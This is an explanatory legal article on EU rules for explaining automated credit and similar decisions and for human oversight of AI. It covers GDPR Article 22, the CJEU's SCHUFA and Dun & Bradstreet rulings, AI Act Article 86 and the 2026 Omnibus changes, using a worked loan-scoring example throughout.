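# Explanation and human oversight of AI decisions under EU law

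## The decisions, the people involved and the rules in force

A bank in the European Union refuses someone a loan because a computer program gave the application a low score. The refusal raises the legal questions of what the bank must tell the applicant and what a person at the bank should have checked before the answer went out. The same questions come up when software ranks job candidates or marks a welfare claim for rejection. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions and requires human oversight of certain AI systems, but it does not fully settle how good the explanation or the oversight has to be.

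### Two regulations and a court

Most of the law on these questions is in two regulations, a type of EU law that binds people and companies in every member state directly. The older one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It protects people whenever a company or public body processes information about them. Police and other law-enforcement work falls under a separate directive, according to the official EUR-Lex summary, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*. The GDPR applies to the refused loan because the bank used the applicant's personal data, and it is not specific to AI. Its Article 22 covers solely automated decisions, meaning decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and in which no human plays a meaningful part.

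The AI Act of 2024 is closer to product safety law. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, bans a few practices outright and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to the *AI Act* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Commission proposed the Act partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage. The page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations. The guidelines also note an exception for fraud detection, so a program that only looks for signs of fraud in loan applications would not be high-risk on this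 ground.

The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on how to interpret unclear wording in the GDPR or the AI Act. Usually a national court hearing a dispute asks it what a provision means, and the answer then guides courts across the Union. An unclear phrase can therefore stay unclear for years, until somebody sues over it and a judge refers the question to the Court. The Court has already interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

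### Who owes what to whom

Both regulations assign duties by role, but they define the roles differently. Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the AI Act's definitions, two of which matter most in a credit decision. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for something other than a personal, non-professional purpose. (Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives both definitions in full.) The affected person is the one the decision is about, whom the GDPR calls the "data subject".

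One organisation can hold several roles at once. If the bank buys its scoring program from a software company, the company is the provider, and the bank is deployer and controller. If the bank builds the program itself, it can be all three, because "putting into service" under the Act includes supply for one's own use, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. The bank can look up how a model it built works, but if it bought the model, it owes the applicant an account of something that another company made and may prefer to keep secret.

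Neither set of definitions adequately describes the employee who monitors the system's output and can depart from it. The best-known risk of that job is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which Article 14 of the AI Act mentions by name.

### A loan decision in numbers

An invented bank makes these terms concrete. Its program takes three facts about each applicant: yearly income, years in the current job and outstanding debt, with money in thousands of euros. These facts are the inputs. A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, and this bank's model turns them into a single number, the score:

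score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − debt

The bank approves a loan when the score is at or above a threshold of 20. One applicant has an income of 30, has been in her job for 2 years and has a debt of 6. Her score is 15 + 4 − 6 = 13, seven points below the threshold, so the bank refuses the loan.

The model only produced the number 13. This led to a refusal because of a threshold that someone at the bank chose, perhaps for reasons unrelated to this applicant, such as how much the bank wants to lend this year. With a threshold of 12, she would have got the loan with the same model and the same facts, so an account of the model alone would leave out part of the reason she was refused.

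Whether such a simple formula is an "AI system" depends on how its weights were set. Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Suppose a learning program worked out the weights from the bank's records of which borrowers repaid. If staff had chosen the weights themselves, the formula would probably fall outside the AI Act, though not outside the GDPR.

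Real scoring models can have hundreds of inputs and combine them in ways that nobody could check by hand. Even with the invented formula, where anyone can see why the score is 13, it is not obvious what the bank should tell the applicant. It could send her the formula, list the three facts it used, tell her that she fell seven points short, or describe a change that would have led to approval. All of these explanations would be true, but which ones are useful depends on what she wants to do next.

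### Three purposes of an explanation

If she wants to contest the decision, she needs to know which facts the bank relied on so that she can look for mistakes. Suppose she has been in her job for six years but a clerk typed 2. The correct score is 15 + 12 − 6 = 21, and the bank should have approved the loan. A list of the inputs is enough for her to find the mistake. She needs the weights to work out whether a mistake matters. An error of a thousand euros in her income, for example, would have moved the score by half a point and would not have changed the decision. If she objects to the rule itself, for instance because years in the job count against parents who have recently gone back to work, she also needs to know how the bank uses her data.

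Or she may accept the refusal and want to improve her chances next time. She then needs to know what she can change and whether the change would be enough. "Your debt lowered your score" is true of this decision, but it could mislead her badly. If she spent six thousand euros paying off the whole debt, her score would rise to 19 and the bank would refuse her again. An explanation for this purpose has to identify changes that would get her next application approved, and it is useful only if the bank still uses the same model and threshold when she reapplies.

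The third purpose is to help the overseer at the bank spot errors, which an explanation can do only if it looks different when the system is wrong. The applicant might, for example, be a nurse who moved to a new hospital two years ago after fifteen years at another. The inputs and arithmetic are correct, but the score may be a poor guide to whether she will repay, because the formula does not count those fifteen years. A screen showing the overseer how income, job and debt add up to 13 would look as sound in her case as in any other. It would help the overseer more to know what the model leaves out, or in which kinds of case it has gone wrong before.

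An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail the other two. A letter with a complete and correct list of inputs helps someone contest the decision but gives little help to someone planning a new application. Evidence that a method of explanation helps applicants does not show that it helps overseers. An explanation is legally sufficient if it meets the duty in whichever EU rule applies, and it might do so without serving all three purposes.

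### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. In 2026 the EU moved the dates that matter most for the refused loan through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once). The Commission had published the proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules, as the law firm White & Case recounts in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

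It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, the requirements for high-risk systems (including human oversight) and the duties of providers and deployers. The new date depends on whether a system is high-risk under Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product safety laws and covers AI in products such as medical devices or lifts.

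| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything in the Act that has no date of its own |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

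The bank's scoring model is an Annex III system, so its delay is sixteen months. Article 86, the Act's own right to an explanation, is not in the postponed sections, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026.

In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, the European Union gave two reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that have to supervise the rules. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification with official EU recognition, is presumed to meet the matching requirement in the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, shows that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the high-risk standards,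 which the Commission had requested in May 2023. The first deadline was April 2025 and the second was August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and deals with quality management at companies that provide AI systems. The others, including whatever the bodies will specify about oversight, were still in preparation.

Banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". One can accept much of her second point without agreeing with the first. The Omnibus does not reword Article 14 or Article 86. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is also the same in substance, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU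 AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A provider that could not tell in 2025 how much oversight was enough now has more time to work it out, but the Omnibus has not made the text clearer.

Besides dates, the Omnibus changes the Act's AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new text, they must take measures to "support the development" of it, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. This duty concerns employees such as loan officers who review a model's scores.

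The treatment of older systems could matter more to applicants. If a system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Act covers its providers and users only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals, the exemption applies by type and model, so once one unit is lawfully in use, further units of the same design are exempt too. A private bank that starts using its formula in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could still be using it in 2035 without ever having come under the high-risk duties. Only systems intended for public authorities face the final deadline of 2030. Lenders refit their models to new data from time to time, so the exemption will often depend on whether new weights count as a significant change in design.

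The dates have not changed again since July. On 24 November 2026, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must carry out before they use an Annex III system. Uuk gave 2 December 2027 as the date for that duty. Until then, an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal has to rely mainly on the GDPR and on sector rules, such as those for consumer credit. The Omnibus leaves the GDPR's protections in place. The amended AI Act "shall not affect" that regulation, apart from two provisions that permit certain uses of personal data.

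## The GDPR right to an explanation as the Court of Justice reads it

In February 2025 the Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, at least for solely automated decisions, and described in general terms what the explanation has to contain. The GDPR's articles on automated decisions do not contain the word "explanation". They give people, such as a loan applicant turned down by a computer program, a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers had argued for years over whether that amounts to a right to an explanation.

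### What the regulation provides

Three GDPR provisions require a controller to give a person "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and requires it to give the information at that moment. Article 14(2)(g) applies when the controller gets the data from somewhere else, as credit agencies often do. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for the information, as part of the general right to find out what data an organisation holds about them. In all three cases, the controller must also disclose that it uses automated decision-making and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. Under the wording of all three provisions, the duty to give meaningful information applies "at least" to decisions under Article 22.

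Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Article 22(2) makes three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22(3) requires a controller that relies on the contract or on consent to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) adds tighter limits for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

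Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, so recital 71 alone would not oblige a bank to explain its decisions.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

In 2016, Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation", letting people ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision. Their paper popularised the phrase well before the regulation applied.

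Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. When a controller collects data under Article 13 or 14, it has not yet made a decision, so it can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests future ones, so in their view it required no more than the other two. The European Parliament had earlier proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the legislators left it in the recital. According to Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, they accept that the regulation mandates certain disclosures but deny that these amount to a full right to explanation.

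Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, arguing that the right followed from the binding articles themselves, whatever the recital added. In their view, information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it and is good enough for that person to use their other rights. They also doubted that an explanation of the system in general could be separated from an explanation of a particular decision. The invented bank's formula (0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − debt) describes the system in general, but anyone who puts in the applicant's figures gets her score of 13. This argument works well for a three-term formula. With hundreds of inputs, a complete description of the system still determines the result in principle, but the applicant could not work it out and would need somebody to explain her case.

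As Mike recounts, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a different problem, a "transparency fallacy" in which people appear to have a remedy but get no real protection from it. Their objection applies whether or not the right to an explanation exists, and it was raised again after the Court ruled that the right exists.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court had to decide who owes an explanation before it reached the question of what one must contain. In consumer lending, one company often calculates a score and another acts on it. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* describes this problem in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a credit agency, produced scores automatically but did not refuse anyone a loan. A bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. Companies had generally assumed that Article 22 did not apply if a human took the last step.

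A lender refused the applicant, called OQ in the judgment, a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

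In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court examined the three conditions of Article 22(1): there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

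The Court treated the agency's score as a decision mainly because a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. Under that reading, the agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had taken no decision. The bank might owe one, but it would generally be unable to give it because it does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

The SCHUFA judgment does not define how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. The only indication is the finding that low scores led to refusal in "almost all cases", which came from the facts of that dispute. A bank that approves a third of applicants with low scores after looking at other documents can argue that SCHUFA does not apply.

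The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Mike writes that most scholars and the Article 29 Working Party, the former group of EU data protection authorities, already took this view, while a minority thought people had to object first. Under the minority's reading, an applicant would have had no protection until she discovered that a program had decided her case. After SCHUFA, an agency whose scores count as decisions acts unlawfully unless it fits one of the three exceptions. The German court doubted that Germany's law on scoring was a valid basis, and the Court left that question for it to decide.

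Suppose the invented bank bought its scores from an agency. The agency would have to explain to the applicant how it reached the score of 13. But the bank chose the threshold of 20, and the agency may not know it. The Court did not decide whether the bank's own refusal is also an automated decision, so the applicant has a clear right to an explanation of the score but a less certain right to an explanation of the threshold.

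### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case on what the explanation must contain came from Vienna. A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified in the judgment as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the information she had received did not allow her to understand how the agency had forecast her behaviour. That ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which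 was supposed to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" requires.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU began with the wording of the GDPR, which differs between equally valid language versions. Where the English version says "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese use words that mean useful, the Romanian uses one that means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The English word and its German counterpart can refer either to how easy the information is to understand or to its value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be useful and relevant as well as clear. It read "logic" in the same way, drawing on the Czech and Polish versions, which refer to procedure and principles. On the wording alone, the right covers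 all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data automatically to reach a result.

For context, the Court next considered Article 12(1), which requires controllers to communicate in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", using clear and plain language. The Court had already held that this applies to everything a person receives under Article 15, and it saw no reason to treat automated decisions differently. The legislators therefore created the requirement of brevity, although the Court gave it a great deal of weight.

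Finally, the Court considered the purpose of the right of access. In general, this right lets people check that their data are correct and that the controller uses them lawfully. For solely automated decisions, its main purpose is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court reasoned that these rights could not fully protect people who had to respond to a decision without first understanding the reasons for it. After considering recital 71, it concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism worked and the result it produced in their case.

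That conclusion rejects the central claim of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, because it covers the particular decision as well as the system. Their best textual point was that Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation and that a recital cannot add one. They were right, but the Court located the right in Article 15, which is binding, and used the recital only to interpret it. Its reasoning is much closer to that of Selbst and Powles, who also started from what the person needs the information for.

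### Why neither a formula nor a list of every step is enough

The Court held that a controller cannot satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the automated process in detail. Neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

Neither a complete list of the steps nor a copy of the model would explain a larger model's decision to an applicant. Suppose the invented bank replaces its formula with a model that combines 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. If every tree uses six questions to reach its answer, the model uses 3,000 for each person. A complete list of those questions with the applicant's answers would be accurate, but it would run to dozens of pages, and she still could not see whether her debt mattered more than her time in the job. A printout of the model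 would be worse, because she would first have to find the questions that applied to her.

The Court also held that the complexity of the operations cannot relieve the controller of its duty to explain, so the bank cannot avoid that duty by arguing that nobody can explain such a model briefly. It has to give an explanation that is simpler than the model.

This is difficult for the controller, because the same judgment requires it to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". There is no conflict for the three-term formula, since a short description of it can be complete. But any short description of 500 trees leaves things out, and the judges did not discuss how much it may omit before it stops describing what the model did.

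A controller may sometimes send a formula, because the Court rejected only the "mere communication" of a "complex" one. The bank's original formula has three terms and needs only school arithmetic. The bank would probably meet the standard better by sending it with the applicant's own figures, the threshold and a sentence or two on what they mean than by describing her "financial profile" in vague prose.

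### The paragraph on varying the data

The judgment comes closest to a practical example in paragraph 62. There the Court wrote that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the person how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court does not use that term.

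The refused applicant might be told that she would have been approved with an income of 44 instead of 30 (22 + 4 − 6 = 20), or with five and a half years in the job instead of two (15 + 11 − 6 = 20). If she had in fact been in the job for six years and a clerk had mistyped the figure, she would learn from the second statement that the error decided her case. She could then contest the refusal with good grounds, without seeing the weights.

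Paragraph 62 is cautiously worded. "Could" leaves the decision to the Vienna court, and "inter alia" means that other kinds of explanation might also suffice. The Court limited the remark to profiling of the kind at issue in the case. It also described counterfactual information as sufficiently transparent and intelligible, which are the requirements of form in Article 12(1), but did not say that it would be complete. A bank that sends only a counterfactual can cite paragraph 62 in its defence, but the applicant can answer that paragraph 61 also entitles her to understand which of her data the bank used, and that the statement about income does not mention her debt.

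The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), is no stronger on this point. It says such information could "in particular be appropriate". On another point, it goes further than the English text of paragraph 61 of the judgment, which requires the person to be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The press release adds "and how they have been used". The addition fits the duty to explain the procedure, but the press release is not binding.

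### The minimum and the limit

The Court gives the answer that binds national courts in paragraph 66. The person may require the controller to explain the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to obtain a specific result, "by means of relevant information" and in the concise, intelligible form already described. When the Court restated the Vienna court's question in paragraph 38, it asked whether the person could demand an "exhaustive explanation". Its answer omits the word "exhaustive", which shows that the right does not extend that far.

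The Court's answer and reasoning imply a minimum standard. The controller must tell the applicant, in terms she can follow, which of her data counted and how it got from those data to her result. The explanation must give her enough information to decide whether to object and on what ground. The standard would probably apply to possible letters from the invented bank as follows.

| What the bank sends | Does it meet the standard? |
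|---|---|
| Her score of 13 and the threshold of 20 | No, because she cannot tell which data the bank used |
| A list of the inputs: income, years in job and debt | Probably not, because she does not learn how they led to a refusal |
| All 500 trees of the larger model | No, because she cannot understand them |
| The three figures, what each did to her score, the threshold, and an income that would have been enough | Probably yes |

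An earlier Swedish case gives the second row some support. In March 2022 the country's data protection authority fined Klarna, a bank and payments company, partly over its notices about automated credit decisions. According to Mike, Klarna had listed the types of data it used, such as contact and financial information, without saying which combinations would lead to a rejection. The authority held that a controller must also disclose the circumstances that always result in a refusal. That case concerned the general notices under Articles 13 and 14, which a company writes before it makes any decision. It would be odd if people were entitled to less information after a refusal, when there is a particular result to explain.

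If the applicant only wants to check that the bank has her correct income, her request falls outside Article 15(1)(h). The opening words of Article 15(1) give her access to the data themselves, as the Court mentioned in paragraph 63. That right applies to any processing of personal data, whether or not a program took the decision.

*Going beyond computer says no examining the right to information* (2026) argues that the Court left open what counts as meaningful information, and proposes filling the gap with ideas from computer science and US standards agencies. The first claim is a little too strong, because the judgment does establish that some information qualifies and some does not. A controller that sends only a score now clearly breaks the law. But the judgment gives no way to measure whether an explanation it does not exclude is good enough. The Vienna court had asked whether the person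 must receive, among other things, the parameters behind a rating, their influence on it and where they came from. The Court answered with its general standard and neither adopted nor rejected the list.

The Court also did not say whether an explanation must be clear to the average applicant or to the person who actually asked for it. An explanation that an accountant finds clear may be useless to someone who has never seen a credit report. When a model has hundreds of inputs, thousands of different variations would have changed the result, and the Court did not say how a controller should choose which to report. A bank could follow paragraph 62 by mentioning either a debt that the applicant can pay off or her age, which she can't change.

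The scope of the right is also unsettled. The Court addressed decisions within Article 22(1) because the Vienna court had asked about those. Mike reports that a case law review by Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos found that national courts disagree on whether Article 15(1)(h) also covers other automated processing. The words "at least in those cases" could extend the duty to less automated decisions or merely allow controllers to volunteer more. If a bank employee carefully reviews every score, the choice between these readings may decide whether the GDPR entitles an applicant to any explanation.

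### Whether the ruling helps people contest decisions

Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the Court undermined its own purpose. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, a blog post from the month after the judgment, he called the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest automated decisions (Metikoš, 2025). He developed the criticism that August in *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025). He argues that by excluding information too technical for a lay person, the Court left controllers to write and select the explanations themselves, although they have an obvious interest in not being held responsible. He compares the right to a sedative because a soothing letter may persuade someone to drop a complaint that a look at the model would have supported.

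Metikoš also distrusts explanations for a technical reason, which is that for some models, different methods of explanation give contradictory accounts of the same output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that such accounts should be called approximations. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". For high-stakes decisions, he would prefer simple models whose workings people can read directly, and he wants independent critics to have as much access as possible. He also expects controllers to cause delays by using the procedure for trade secrets, which sends disputed information to an authority or a court.

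The line about accuracy goes further than the wording of the judgment allows. The controller has to explain the procedure "actually applied", so a false explanation breaches the duty. The line is more plausible as a description of the applicant's position in practice, because she receives a few sentences from the organisation that refused her and has nothing to compare them with. The Court held that sending technical material is not enough and that controllers need not always disclose the full algorithm, but it did not hold that technical material must stay secret. This may make little difference in practice, since few banks will disclose more than they have to.

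One argument for putting intelligibility first is that the GDPR gives the right to contest a decision to the person it is about, who usually has no expert and often has very little money at stake. CK wanted a phone contract for €10 a month. If a controller could comply by sending the full model, it could overwhelm her with accurate material and still claim to have disclosed everything. A short explanation would at least let her see whether there is anything to contest. Metikoš himself mentions research showing that people value transparent procedures and a chance to take part even when these do not change the outcome, though he warns that this can make them easier to manipulate.

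The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they concern different readers. The applicant needs an explanation she can understand, and an expert acting for her needs the weights or the model. The hypothetical applicant who objects that a rule on years in the job disadvantages parents returning to work could begin her challenge with that explanation. To prove that the rule harms parents as a group, she would need data about other applicants, which no explanation of her own case would contain. The Court read Article 15(1)(h) with the applicant in mind and did not create a matching right for her expert. The arguments for plain language do not address that part of Metikoš's criticism.

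### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission proposed a separate omnibus for data law (file number 2025/0360) that would change the opening of Article 22. Instead of giving a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, the text would state that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases that are already exceptions.

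Decisions outside those cases would stay unlawful, so the new opening changes the emphasis more than the result. The addition to the contract exception matters more, because a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Commission's wording would defeat an argument that applicants can make today, that a bank does not need a fully automated refusal because an employee could have read the application.

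The Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate, first removed the change and then restored part of it. On 20 February, the country holding its presidency circulated a first compromise draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone.

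According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second draft, the presidency reinstated a weaker amendment in April that leaves the right not to be subject to automated decisions, the prohibition and the three exceptions unchanged. It moved the point about contracts to a recital, under which a solely automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have taken it. The third draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, keeps that recital and adds that a controller with several equally effective automated options should use the least intrusive. A bank would still benefit, but less securely than from a change to Article 22 itself, because a recital only guides interpretation.

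The May draft does not amend Article 15, so the right that the Court recognised would survive, but it changes when controllers may refuse requests under that article. The Commission had wanted to let controllers refuse people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A bank might have tried to use this ground against an applicant who wanted the information to contest a refusal, even though the Court regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of asking. The Council's draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention.

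Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists the position's main changes to the GDPR, on matters such as personal data and AI training, and does not mention Article 22. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. By late October it had none, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its 2018 form, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

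## The AI Act's right to an explanation and the sector rules that come before it

If a bank employee carefully reads a loan applicant's score before refusing the loan, the GDPR may give the applicant no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act could, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. But it covers only certain AI systems, and it applies only where no other EU rule gives the same right. The directives on consumer credit and platform work, which have deadlines in late 2026, contain more detailed rights that will often apply instead.

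### Who can ask, and about which systems

Article 86 applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects, or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover "the role of the AI system" in reaching the decision, as well as the decision's "main elements". The European Commission's *Article 86* page reproduces the full text.

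The person's own view of the harm counts, so the refused applicant does not have to prove that the bank breached a fundamental right before the bank must explain its decision, which she could hardly do without the explanation. The effect must be adverse, however, according to most of the legal commentary reviewed in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Someone who got the loan could not use Article 86 to find out why, though someone charged a high interest rate probably could.

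Annex III covers much more than credit. Wendehorst and Dorffner's list includes systems used to decide on university admission, grade students or detect cheating in exams. It also includes systems used to target job advertisements, filter applications, allocate work or assess employees. Others are used to set prices for life and health insurance, evaluate claims for public benefits or rank emergency calls. Within Annex III, Article 86 excludes only point 2, on safety components in critical infrastructure such as power grids. It also excludes every system that is high-risk under Annex I, so a patient has no right under Article 86 when a hospital bases a treatment decision on AI in a medical device.

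Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, so the bank owes the explanation even if it bought its scoring program from a software company. It is less clear who owes it if a credit agency runs the model and sells the bank only the resulting score. The agency then looks like the deployer, but the bank takes the decision, so on a literal reading Article 86 might bind neither of them. A court could close that gap by treating the score itself as a decision, as the Court of Justice did in SCHUFA. It could also hold that the bank uses the agency's system and is therefore a deployer too.

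Article 6(3) also exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This might cover a program that only sorts applications into folders. The exemption excludes any system that profiles people, so a credit-scoring model cannot qualify.

Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption limits Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that most think it does, because the article requires a high-risk system and an exempt system is not one. A decision can also hardly be based on output that doesn't materially influence it. But deployers might then avoid the duty whenever they liked by claiming that the system had played a minor part, which is what the person wants to check. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that Article 86 should not apply if the system is exempt as the provider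 designed it, but that the deployer of a high-risk system should not be able to argue that it used the system only in a minor way on this occasion. This distinction is sensible because the Act requires a provider that relies on the exemption to document its reasons before it sells the system, while a deployer would usually make the argument only after someone had complained.

### How much the output must have mattered

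Article 86 applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, but recital 171 describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on that output. The difference matters whenever an employee has real influence over the decision.

Suppose the invented bank lets a loan officer add up to five points to the score after an interview. The first applicant, with 13 points, could reach 18 at most and would still miss the threshold of 20. Another applicant scores 17, and the officer adds one point. He also ends on 18, but three extra points would have got him the loan. The model supplied 17 of his 18 points, so in one sense the refusal rests mainly on its output, but in another it rests on the officer's opinion of him. The bank therefore has an argument for refusing him an explanation if "mainly" is the test, but he has a right to one if the score only has to be part of the basis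 for the decision.

Wendehorst and Dorffner read Article 86 broadly, as covering in principle any use of a system that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the result. They say that the legislators deliberately made it wider than Article 22 GDPR. On a common view, Article 22 did not apply if a human reviewed the individual case, even if automation bias led the reviewer to agree with the machine most of the time. They concede that SCHUFA removed much of the need for a separate right by extending Article 22 to scores on which a lender draws strongly. But they argue that one can't assume the legislators passed a rule that adds nothing, so "on the basis of" must still reach further than Article 22.

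The order of events weakens that argument. The European Parliament added the right in its June 2023 version of the Act; neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's version had contained one. The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023, one day after the SCHUFA judgment. They may well have meant to add something to Article 22 as people understood it before the judgment. Wendehorst also has a stake in the provision. She had proposed individual rights of this kind in an earlier opinion for the same ministry, and the 2025 opinion traces Article 86 at least indirectly to those proposals.

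A better reason for the broad reading is that the person asking cannot know how much the output counted in the decision, and the article entitles them to learn this, as "the role of the AI system". If the right depended on the output being the main factor, the applicant with 17 points would need the explanation to show that he was entitled to it. A recital also cannot narrow the wider wording of an article.

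### What the bank would have to write

The GDPR right concerns the logic of the automated processing, while Article 86 concerns the decision, including whatever people at the bank added. The "role of the AI system" would cover what the system produced, when the officer saw it and whether the officer could depart from it. The "main elements of the decision" should include the threshold of 20, because the bank applied it to refuse the loan. If an outside agency calculated the score, Article 86 would give the applicant a stronger claim to learn the threshold than the GDPR, under which her right to learn it is then uncertain.

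It is less certain how far the bank must explain the score itself. The bank could write that a scoring model gave her application 13 points, that it requires 20, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. That explanation would describe the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. It would not show her which facts the model used, so she could not discover that a clerk had typed two years in the job instead of six.

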